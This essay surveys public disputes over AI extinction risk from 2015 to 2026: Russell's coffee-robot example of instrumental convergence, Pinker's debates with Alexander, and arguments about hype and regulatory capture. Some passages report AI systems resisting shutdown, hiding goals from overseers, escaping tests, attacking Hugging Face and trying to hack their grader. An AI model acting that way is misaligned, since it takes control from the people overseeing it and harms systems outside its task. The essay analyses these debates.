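The computer scientist Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, replied in kind at a conference in March 2015, saying he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. The word "evil" kept the discussion on demons, but his explanation of the joke was more substantive. In a few hundred years Mars might be crowded and polluted, he said, but nobody can do productive work on that now. This combines a forecast that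 very capable AI is far away with a claim that early research on controlling it would be wasted. The claim doesn't follow from the forecast, because some problems take a long time to solve.

Russell answered in *Human Compatible* that AI research was more like a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe there. Neither version of the analogy proves anything, but Russell's identifies the disagreement, which is whether researchers trying to build human-level AI can leave the problem of control until they have succeeded.

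The dispute became more exact and more personal in September 2016, when Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in *MIT Technology Review* headlined "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity." He had polled 193 distinguished researchers, the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and 80 replied. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked the fellows when they thought "we will achieve" it. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent chose never. Etzioni combined the last two groups and concluded that 92.5 percent of respondents saw superintelligence as beyond the foreseeable horizon.

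A poll of experts can be good evidence if it asks the right question. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) objected that Etzioni's poll asked only when superintelligent AI would arrive, not whether it would threaten humanity, although the headline reported an answer to that question. Russell had taken part in the poll and chosen "more than 25 years," so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known people worried about AI among the experts who weren't. Dafoe, a political scientist, and Russell also pointed out that the same figures would have supported the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable."

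The single question also didn't measure how uncertain the respondents were. Someone who saw a 40 percent chance of superintelligence within 25 years and someone who saw a 1 percent chance would both sensibly tick "more than 25 years," even though the difference matters a great deal to a person deciding whether to prepare.

Bostrom had used a survey that did ask the 100 most cited AI researchers about danger. Dafoe and Russell report that more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad or extremely bad for humanity on balance. That is a better question, but only 29 of the 100 replied, so "more than half" may be as few as 15 people. Neither survey could show what experts in general believed. Etzioni's gave some support to the narrower claim that few leading researchers thought superintelligence was close, but Bostrom had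 written that his argument didn't depend on that.

Etzioni had also quoted an unnamed AAAI fellow who called Bostrom a professional scaremonger and likened him to Donald Trump. Dafoe and Russell called the article an *ad hominem* attack that used the survey as a pretext. Their own tone was hardly neutral. They accused Etzioni of springing a "trap" and called his argument that pessimists ignore AI's benefits "nonsense." They answered that argument soundly by pointing out that an engineer who studies how a nuclear power station might melt down isn't overlooking cheap electricity.

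Etzioni's response, dated November 2, 2016, appears below their article. He apologized for using the Trump quotation and said he had already apologized to Bostrom by email, and that Bostrom had accepted. He also said that scientists should judge statements about AI risk by data, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. His only comment on the remaining differences was that "time will tell." He did not answer the objection to the poll's wording or explain how an expert's belief that superintelligence is more than 25 years away shows that the expert sees no threat in it.

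### The coffee robot, 2019

The 2019 exchange stayed closest to the technical claim, although it took its title from a film. That September, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published "Don't Fear the Terminator" in *Scientific American*. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two evolved together in primates. In their view, AI systems didn't go through natural selection, so they have no survival instinct that could give rise to such a drive. Intelligence alone doesn't produce a wish to dominate, they wrote, "any more than horns do." They were more concerned about people using AI as a weapon and about its effect on jobs.

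"Don't Fear the Terminator," an article by Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, has a title that uses cultural framing, but its argument is about where drives come from, and it is right about the films. LeCun posted it on Facebook, where several prominent researchers argued about it in the comments. Ben Pace later copied the thread to LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI risk.

A commenter named Elliot Olds pointed out that the article had skipped the main argument, instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on an AI having a survival instinct. For example, an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down because it could no longer make money.

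Russell then illustrated the point with a toy example of a robot in a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent choosing one action after another. The robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby has a small chance of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best solution is for the robot to press the button. Russell stressed that nobody had given this robot hatred or a survival instinct.

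If the coffee is worth 1 and *p* is the chance that the person switches the robot off before the coffee arrives, then leaving the person alone is worth 1 − *p* on average. Pressing the button is worth 1, so the robot presses it whenever *p* is above zero.

The thread briefly turned personal. LeCun said the example would matter only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines but stupid enough to give them moronic objectives without safeguards. He also posted an excerpt from a magazine article in which Russell had said that people had explained the point to LeCun "in very simple terms," and introduced it as the passage where Russell called him stupid. Yoshua Bengio, who had recently shared the Turing Award with LeCun, asked him how he would respond to Russell's actual point.

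LeCun gave five answers. He said the robot would have no reason to stay on once it had delivered the coffee. Designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards. If the machine misbehaved unexpectedly, they could add terms to its objective, much as laws and education modify what people want. He also said that any machine is physically vulnerable, and that a second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power, because specialized machines beat general ones.

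Zador disputed that pressing the button was the best solution. A robot that isn't all-powerful would risk retaliation, and people might build other robots to protect themselves. Russell replied sarcastically that this was like denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because the answer would be different if one of the 2s were a 3. He had shown that the behavior follows in the example as he defined it, so arguing about whether engineers would install a lust for power missed the point.

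All three positions fit into one inequality. Let *c* be the penalty that designers attach to harming the person, and let *r* be the cost the robot can expect from retaliation. Pressing the button is then worth 1 − *c* − *r*, and the robot presses only if

*p* > *c* + *r*.

Russell's example sets both costs to zero. LeCun thought that competent engineers would make *c* large, and Zador thought that the world would make *r* large. Both views are consistent with the inequality. But the inequality suggests that a capable machine with a goal is harmless only if causing harm carries a high cost for it, whereas the article had suggested that a machine is harmless unless someone gives it a drive to dominate.

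The argument for LeCun's side is that engineers do add such penalties. He compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes, which nobody sells because it would certainly kill people. He also argued that subgoals are much weaker motives than built-in goals, and asked why intelligent but solitary animals such as orangutans would otherwise show so little interest in domination.

But a penalty covers only the actions its designers thought of. If they penalize pressing the button, the robot might lock the kitchen door instead, for which *c* is zero. They can add a new term later only if the machine lets them, and it has the same kind of reason to protect its objective as to stay on. Retaliation also deters a machine less as it gets better at avoiding detection, so *r* shrinks when people most need it.

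The shutdown tests by Schlatter and colleagues, in which some leading models interfered with a shutdown mechanism, count somewhat against LeCun's position. Developers train such models to follow instructions, which is the kind of safeguard he had in mind, and it didn't always work. But the models were in test environments, and LeCun could fairly answer that engineers find faulty safeguards by testing them. By the end of the thread, the two sides were arguing about how hard it is to write safeguards, which is a better argument than the one they began with and one that experiments can inform.

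### Pinker and his critics, 2018 to 2023

A year earlier, Pinker had reached much the same position as Zador and LeCun. His 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* argues that reason and science have made life better and can continue to. In a chapter on existential threats, he traces the fear of AI to two mistakes about intelligence.

Pinker argues that it is a mistake to confuse intelligence with motivation. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goal itself must come from elsewhere. Humans got their goals from natural selection, a competitive process that gave them a desire to beat rivals along with the ability to reason. A designed system need not have that desire. Pinker also cites women as an example of an advanced form of intelligence that evolved without the urge to conquer.

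The other mistake, in Pinker's view, is to treat intelligence as a power that can solve any problem. He thinks scenarios based on this idea are self-refuting. They require people brilliant enough to design an all-powerful machine, yet foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. The machine must also be able to rewire brains while misunderstanding a simple instruction. Pinker regards the ability to work out what a speaker means as part of intelligence, not a separate feature that engineers might forget to add.

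The chapter stops addressing the technical claim when it makes the remark about women. Pinker had put the same thought more bluntly in a 2015 essay for the website Edge, writing that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto the concept of intelligence. At most, this explains why certain people believe the claim, and Omohundro and Bostrom had already published arguments for it that don't involve masculinity.

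Pinker's two technical points are more interesting, partly because they are in tension. If goals come from outside intelligence, then a machine can understand exactly what its owner meant without having the goal of doing it. Pinker's first point is nearly the same as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from which Bostrom drew an alarming conclusion. Pinker can draw a reassuring one only if engineers succeed in making "do what people mean" the machine's goal. His reason for expecting this is that engineers develop AI like other technologies, gradually and with several requirements in mind, and test it before they use it. This is his most persuasive argument, and it shifts the dispute to whether tests will catch the dangerous failures while people can still correct them.

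*Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (Freitas-Groff, 2018) replied to Pinker's concern that worrying about AI would waste resources. Freitas-Groff agreed that resources matter but thought the objection assumed what it needed to prove, since people should spend money on AI risk if and only if the risk is serious. He also argued that past mistaken predictions can't justify dismissing every new one, and that the careful case for AI safety is that the risk is small but worth some effort.

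Pinker had also warned about the psychological effects of a constant "drumbeat of doom." He cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the outlook was bleak enough for people to concentrate on themselves and their loved ones. In *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, the philosopher Phil Torres countered that writers on risk had considered such effects, and that their work also stresses how valuable the future could be, which is a reason for hope. Even if Pinker is right about the effects, they matter for how to talk about a danger but don't show whether it exists. The survey also can't show that warnings cause people to withdraw, because people who already feel hopeless may be more likely to believe that the end is near.

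Later contributions moved further from AI itself. Torres wrote another attack for the magazine *Salon*, which ended by advising readers not to assume that Pinker's scholarship was reliable and to search the book for errors, "perhaps intentionally concealed." In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, the blogger remarked that Torres "seems to have it in for the New Atheists." A commenter on *Critique of Existential Threats chapter in Enlightenment Now*, a discussion at the Effective Altruism Forum, praised Torres for tracking down quotations that had lost their context. (Effective altruism is a philanthropic and intellectual movement that funds much AI safety work.) The same commenter thought the critique too uncharitable to work as public communication, and suspected that Pinker was mostly on their side. Checking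 sources is legitimate, but suggesting that Pinker hid errors on purpose attacks his character, and it gave his defenders something easier to answer than instrumental convergence.

Pinker returned to the subject in 2022, during a discussion of whether language models would keep improving as they grew. According to *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Pinker and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus were among those more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Alexander and Aaronson, a computer scientist, were more impressed by its abilities. Pinker again mocked the idea that "an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination."

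Readers commenting on the Alignment Forum's copy of the same post said that Pinker seemed not to have understood the argument, and one suggested that he might never have read about instrumental convergence. That suggestion is probably wrong, since he had debated Russell on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in 2020. It seems more likely that he knew the argument and thought it was a disguised version of the alpha-male one.

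By 2023 the criticism had widened to the people making the claim. *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes him as saying that the AI-risk community "shares a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. The rationalists are a loose movement, centered on Yudkowsky's writing, that tries to reason with fewer biases. The habit is to start from a couple of assumptions and add one dubious step after another. That is fair to criticize, but the remark about membership adds nothing to the criticism. Someone who wanted to answer it would need to know which assumption was dubious, and describing a community's habit doesn't identify one.

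### Pinker and Alexander, September to November 2026

On September 8, 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. His farewell note said that AI developers sincerely think their work could wipe out humanity by about 2030, and denied that this was a marketing stunt. Eight days later, a software engineer responded to the resulting attention with *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), a long history of the rationalist community. It describes salvation stories, abusive experiments, race science and a fondness for autocracy, and argues that this history matters now that the community's alumni want the public to trust them on AI. The history may well matter to trust, but it has no bearing on the technical question of how an advanced AI would behave.

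Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate on September 20. He wrote on X that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should defend his position against someone who would push back. In a second post, he accused Pinker of making or promoting personal attacks: that people fear AI only because they are male, that nobody can trust them because they live "unconventional lifestyles," and that others should laugh them out of the room. Alexander has written at length about AI's capabilities, but these posts were about how Pinker had treated people who fear AI.

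In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined to debate, saying he would fire his pistol into the ground, as duelists sometimes did to end a quarrel. He called formal debates with an audience vote "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool," because they reduce a complicated issue to two sides and reward clever insults. He recalled that in the only one he had done, the writer Malcolm Gladwell opened by calling his hair effeminate. Pinker apologized for any inadvertent offense, praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, and said he had never publicly disagreed with him. He still thought most of the doom scenarios were preposterous, but asked Alexander to distinguish an attack on an idea from an attack on a person.

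That distinction is sound, but Pinker didn't always observe it in his earlier writing. Calling a scenario preposterous attacks an idea, while attributing it to alpha-male psychology, or mentioning who belongs to the community that holds it, is partly about the people. So Alexander's complaint had some basis, though his summary was harsher than what Pinker had published about men.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth. But he wrote that he "didn't propose a debate in order to seek truth" and had proposed one because California law forbade a duel. He called Pinker's public writing on AI dishonorable, and said it would be satisfying to read Pinker's sentences to him on a stage and ask "Really?" after each. He planned to answer Pinker's arguments first and impugn his honor afterward. This order makes it fairly easy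 to separate the technical dispute from the quarrel.

Pinker argued in his letter that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity of power that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems, bad at others, and limited by its knowledge, which it can get only by observation and experiment.

Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that he needs no deeper theory. He added evidence that abilities tend to rise together. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which psychologists summarize as the general factor *g*, and studies have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. In AI, the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and forecast politics best,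 often without special training in those skills. Pinker had discussed *g* before, in an email discussion that Hanania published in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* after writing about diminishing returns to intelligence.

Both can be right, because abilities can rise together and still be very uneven in any one system. The loss-of-control argument depends on a machine outperforming people at the abilities that matter for gaining and keeping control, such as planning and deceiving. It doesn't matter much whether one number summarizes those abilities. Alexander's correlations suggest that they will probably develop along with the rest.

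Pinker's remark about experiment is harder to dismiss. A machine can't deduce the behavior of a new pathogen or a foreign army from first principles, and experiments take time and leave traces, so a sudden, flawless takeover is less plausible. The objection is weaker against a slow loss of control, in which the machine can learn from the same experiments and mistakes as everyone else.

Alexander had the better evidence on whether AI progress would level off. According to Alexander, Pinker began doubting in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that AI would get much more intelligent. In 2022 they disagreed over questions such as how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and adds one. GPT-3 got such questions wrong, and Pinker guessed that larger models would too. In 2023 he noted that the models of the day couldn't work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was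 alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." GPT-4 could answer the trophy question. Alexander wrote that by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model slightly beyond GPT-6 had solved Navier–Stokes, a famous open problem about the equations of fluid flow.

Alexander accepted that progress will level off eventually, but said nobody has a good argument for putting the limit at any particular place, including just below human ability. This is a fair point, and Pinker's record strengthens it. However, it rebuts a confident prediction of a plateau more than it supports a confident prediction that there won't be one. Alexander was also slightly unfair to the 2023 remark, since progress can continue without being exponential.

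Pinker (2026) replied at length on November 23 in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, taking up Alexander's taunt and asking "Really?" of the other side's predictions. The reply opens with a passage from "AI 2027," a scenario Alexander helped write, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones. Pinker observes that Alexander has put the probability of human extinction from AI between one in five and one in three, higher than the probability of Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. He also notes that the scenario's most likely year was 2027, then about six weeks away. That joke is less fair, because the passage he quotes sets the killing in mid-2030.

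The essay's main argument is about probability. NetEase's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* (2026), a condensed Chinese translation whose title means "Will AI really destroy humanity?", lays out six conditions for extinction:

1. Someone builds an AI with truly superhuman powers of invention.
2. The AI acquires the goal, or subgoal, of killing every human being.
3. It hides this from the engineers who build, test and monitor it, and escapes their control.
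4. It obtains the physical means to kill more than 8 billion people, including those on islands and in submarines and bunkers.
5. It defeats resistance from governments, armies, health systems and other AIs at every stage.
6. It carries out the whole plan without a serious mistake in an unpredictable world.

For the total to reach 30 percent, each of the six conditions needs a probability of about 82 percent (0.82⁶ ≈ 0.30). This is Pinker's strongest argument because it turns a complaint about far-fetched stories into a calculation that anyone can repeat. To answer it, Alexander would have to say which steps he considers that likely.

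Alexander's side has two good replies. First, the conditions aren't independent, because a machine that satisfies the first is much more likely to satisfy the rest. If the first has a 50 percent chance, and each later one has a 90 percent chance once the earlier ones hold, the total is again about 30 percent. Second, the list describes only one route to catastrophe. The NetEase translation itself mentions a story in which a machine's industry kills people by producing enough waste heat to boil the oceans, even though the machine needs no goal of killing anyone. Existential risk also includes a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive.

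Pinker can answer that 90 percent is a remarkable level of confidence about unprecedented events. But his calculation is less reassuring than it sounds. If each of the six conditions had an even chance, the probability of extinction would be about 1.6 percent. This is far below Alexander's estimate, but few people would board an airplane with that chance of crashing.

Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard written in the novelist's voice, records more of the exchange. Pinker called numerical estimates of doom "moods with decimal points." He argued that AI's dependence on human-made chips and electricity protects people, while Alexander expected people to hand over that control themselves. This is a real disagreement about how people will behave, and it may matter more than the dispute over *g*. Pinker also called concern for the suffering of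 machines "depraved," a moral judgment on a separate subject. The scorecard finds that both men think AI is dangerous and want to regulate it, and complains that "the public sees a frightened man and a calm man" without learning what they disagree about.

That is too harsh on the two texts, which both contain long technical arguments, but it may be accurate about what reached people who saw only the challenge and the refusal. Pinker took his case to a podcast four days after the essay. The episode description for *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026) lists no questions about honor, only technical ones about whether intelligence brings a desire for power, what "superintelligence" means and where the probabilities come from.

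### What brought the arguments back

In these four records, both camps moved away from the technical claim. Musk did so by invoking a demon and Alexander by invoking a duel. Ng, Etzioni and Pinker did the same from the other side, and Russell's sarcasm gave LeCun a reason to talk about manners. The discussions returned to the technical claim when someone stated it briefly enough for an opponent to identify the disputed part, as Russell did with the coffee robot and Pinker with his six conditions. Apologies helped less. Etzioni and Pinker both apologized gracefully, but neither changed his position on AI in doing so.

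Krueger, an AI researcher, offers a different explanation in *Facing AI extinction*. He thinks the dismissals have mainly cultural and historical causes. He says that after several cycles of hype, researchers stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded, and when outsiders raised the question, researchers dismissed them as ignorant and their worries as science fiction. He adds that AI researchers often don't know the arguments. The historical account fits Ng's remark quite well. The charge of ignorance doesn't fit LeCun, who recited the argument for instrumental convergence before giving five objections to it, and it probably doesn't fit Pinker. People who know an argument can still prefer to answer a weaker one, particularly when other people are making it.

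Four cases can't show how often any of this happens. These disputes are on record because famous people argued in public, whereas a researcher who found a mistake in Bostrom and mentioned it to a colleague would have left no record. All four took place in English, mostly between men who already knew of each other. The 2019 thread is conveniently available because someone on a forum sympathetic to Russell's side copied it. The cases also can't show that a joke or an insult caused a discussion to go wrong, since nobody knows how Ng would have answered Musk if Musk had talked about objectives instead of demons. To estimate how common the pattern is, a researcher would have to choose exchanges by a rule fixed in advance and include unremarkable ones.

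## Disputes about advocates' motives, 2023 to 2026

Until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, most people who warned about superintelligence weren't selling AI. Over the next few months the heads of the leading AI companies joined them, and listeners had good reason to ask why a company would tell the public that its own product might kill everyone.

Some critics argue that advocates warn of danger because it makes a product look powerful, which is the *hype argument*. Others suspect *regulatory capture*, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to shut out competitors. Still others think the advocates are sincere and blame the ideology of their movement. People often combine these arguments, although the hype argument assumes the fear is faked and so conflicts with the third.

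### The pause letter and the hype argument

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk signed it. The letter supported its claim that such systems pose profound risks by citing "Stochastic Parrots," a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by the linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their colleagues.

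Bender, Gebru and two of their co-authors rejected the letter within days. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought that fearmongering and hype overshadowed them. They thought the harm came from what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers, taking other people's data and concentrating power in a few hands. They also connected the letter to *longtermism*, the view that protecting the far future should be a top moral priority. Because they were arguing about priorities, they did not discuss whether people could control a much more capable successor to GPT-4.

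Some evidence about motives was awkward for the letter's supporters. Musk had incorporated an AI company, xAI, that month, and a pause would have given it time to catch up. His foundation had supplied 3.5 million of the institute's 4 million euros in 2021, according to *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, an April 2023 Techdirt article by the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt.

Weiss-Blatt made the hype argument at length. She collected frightening remarks by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, including that the bad outcome would be "lights out for all of us," and concluded that fear was part of the company's marketing strategy. She quoted the journalist Brian Merchant, who reasoned that a company selling "fearsome power" needn't worry about scaring off customers. She also borrowed a comparison from another journalist, Joseph Bernstein, who argued that people who said Facebook propaganda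 had swung elections were, in effect, telling advertisers that Facebook could persuade anyone of anything.

For this to explain why companies issue warnings, the warnings must attract customers, investors or staff, and companies must issue them for that reason. The Facebook comparison shows how alarm can help a company's sales, but there the alarm came from the company's critics. Weiss-Blatt's evidence about Altman also counts against her argument. In 2016, when OpenAI was a young nonprofit with no chatbot to advertise, Altman already named an AI attack among the ways the world might end, and listed the guns, gold and gas masks he had stored in case.

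Weiss-Blatt extended the argument to people with no AI product, writing that for Yudkowsky and the technology critic Tristan Harris, the panic is the product. But an argument this broad applies to everyone, because nonprofits always need donations and professors always want readers. In her checklist for spotting an "AI doomer," she also assumes from the start that the extinction scenarios are fake. The first of its seven criteria is making up fake scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity, and another is having watched or read too much science fiction.

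The hype argument is most persuasive when a product is weaker than its makers imply. In early 2023, a skeptic could reasonably believe this about chatbots, which often invented facts. That view was harder to defend by the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within about a week of each other that models had escaped from tests and entered real computer systems without permission, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

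### Regulatory capture

In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing the most capable AI models. Andreessen replied the next month in an essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's distinction between two groups that support laws restricting alcohol sales: Baptists, who think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers, who profit from illegal sales. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if the government approved a few suppliers and protected them from start-ups and open-source software.

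Regulation can benefit large AI companies even if everyone who supports it is honest. Suppose testing, lawyers and paperwork cost every developer $10 million a year. A company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1 percent of it on compliance, and a company with revenue of $50 million would spend 20 percent. If that cost drove the small company out of the market, the large one might gain more than it spent on compliance.

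Writers well to Andreessen's left also saw this danger. In *AI Risks*, Schneier and Sanders (2023) argued that the rules favored by Altman and by Meta's Mark Zuckerberg would be expensive to comply with and would probably protect the leading companies. They also reported that large American companies had pleaded for their general-purpose systems to be exempt from the strictest parts of the European Union's AI law. If burdensome rules protected these companies, one might expect them to have welcomed such rules in Europe. Self-interest can explain both positions, since a company may want a light rule and fear a heavy one. Legislators therefore can't judge whether a given rule is good by pointing to that motive.

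The best-known dispute over regulatory capture came in October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay comparing people facing AI to a child afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, except that the shapes are real creatures. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's AI adviser at the time, replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He blamed the company for a frenzy of state lawmaking that he said was hurting start-ups. Anthropic had supported one such law, California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

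Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a week later. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue under $500 million, and said it made no sense for Anthropic to harm start-ups when tens of thousands of them were its customers. The exemption is a good answer to the charge about start-ups, but it doesn't address the narrower charge that Anthropic gains on its large rivals whenever a law requires what Anthropic already does.

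### Ideology

The most ambitious argument about ideology comes from a 2024 paper by Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres on what they call the TESCREAL bundle. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, had earlier defended writers on existential risk against Pinker.

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, money and ideas, and that they descend from twentieth-century eugenics, the project of improving humanity by controlling who has children. In their view, the movements' hope for a future full of enhanced or digital people drives the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost anything a human mind can. They place people who promise utopia and people who fear extinction in the same tradition, because both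 groups believe that AGI will decide humanity's future.

Some connections between effective altruism and AI companies are easy to document. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder with ties to the movement, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). *Time* found close ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders. People who feared AGI helped create the companies now building it.

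The bundle includes both people who want a worldwide ban on superintelligence and people who want to build it as fast as possible, so their shared intellectual origins don't make them allies. For anyone writing a law, this difference matters more than what they have in common. An idea's origins also don't show that it is false. Scientists still use the statistical methods that Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher invented, though all three were eugenicists.

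Gebru and Torres also make a technical argument, which deserves an answer regardless of who makes it. Engineers test a product against a stated purpose. A system meant to do everything has no such purpose, so nobody can specify the conditions under which it should work or show that it is safe. Gebru and Torres recommend building narrower systems instead. Russell would disagree about the remedy, since he wants to redesign how machines get their goals, but he would agree that it is dangerous to build a powerful system that nobody has properly specified.

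Schneier and Sanders had used the ideology argument too, and advised readers to decode the motives behind each camp's vocabulary. They warned that a dogmatic longtermist would sacrifice the well-being of people alive today to prevent a prophesied extinction. The first commenter below their essay on Schneier's blog objected that many forecasters now expected human-level AI within ten years. Someone who expects a catastrophe in ten years can worry about it without being a longtermist. The essay also cites a claim about the technology itself, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thinks existential dangers won't be sudden and people will have time to change course. If he is right, there is much less to fear, regardless of what anyone believes about future generations.

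### September 2026

All of these arguments returned within a week in September 2026. That summer, experimental OpenAI models had escaped from a secure test, reached the internet and jointly attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store code. In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI laboratories had called for ways to pace development of the most advanced models.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. In seven posts on X, he wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" and tried to answer in advance the argument that such warnings are hype. He said that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If that argument were right, the reverse should be true, since a company that profits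 from fear should sound more frightened in public, but readers had only Coxon's word for what was said in private.

He also discussed why people who believe this keep building AI. He thought many at OpenAI hadn't grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He offered little technical detail beyond the Hugging Face attack, which he called a warning shot.

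Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He later used ridicule to argue for caution, telling the BBC's *Newsnight* that anyone who ignored the experts would have to be a "moron."

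On September 12, 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each leading company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then an attempt at global coordination. Altman and Musk responded favorably.

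Amodei mentioned that people had accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. He had used the word "doomerism" himself in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he criticized "some of the least sensible voices" for discussing AI risk in language reminiscent of religion or science fiction. He had hoped to set himself apart from those people, but within days the president's allies were treating him as the leader of that group.

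Trump had already dismissed calls for a slowdown while visiting Ireland. On Monday, September 14, he published six posts on his Truth Social. He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and described the hoax as the belief that AI would destroy the world and that robots would march into cities, according to an Agence France-Presse report, RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He compared it with the investigation of his links to Russia and with warnings about climate change. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Neither Coxon nor Amodei had mentioned marching robots, an image that came from films.

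Trump also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy," a question Stan (2026) quotes in full in *“I am the Hoax Buster,” Trump says of AI safety fears*. The question doesn't help his case that the danger is imaginary. If the rules would ruin the companies, their leaders are speaking against their own interests, which makes the warning more credible. If the leaders want rules that suit them, the rules won't ruin them, but the danger could still be real.

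Others in government joined in. A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism," and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Sacks, by then a former official, described a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organizations with ties to effective altruism. Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed the president. The administration had its own reasons to want the subject closed. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, mentions its fear of losing ground to China and its worry that a slowdown could bring down a stock market that AI shares had raised.

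A memo then began to circulate in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a political adviser to Trump wrote it, and that it accuses effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families." The memo lists abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, and names Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. Amodei denies being a member, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, said in 2025 that she doesn't identify with the term. Her husband once led a philanthropy devoted to AI safety, so the memo is right about at least one connection. Even if all the memo's claims were true, they wouldn't show whether an AI agent will attack a website its operators never mentioned.

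On the same Monday as Trump's posts, the science writer Philip Ball dismissed the warnings from a very different position. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) wanted urgent laws against fraud, deepfakes and the theft of artists' work. He thought Coxon and Hubinger were sincere but complained that interviewers hadn't pressed them, since nobody had asked Hubinger how he arrived at a risk of extinction above 10 percent within a decade, and Coxon had answered a request for a scenario by pointing to the Hugging Face attack.

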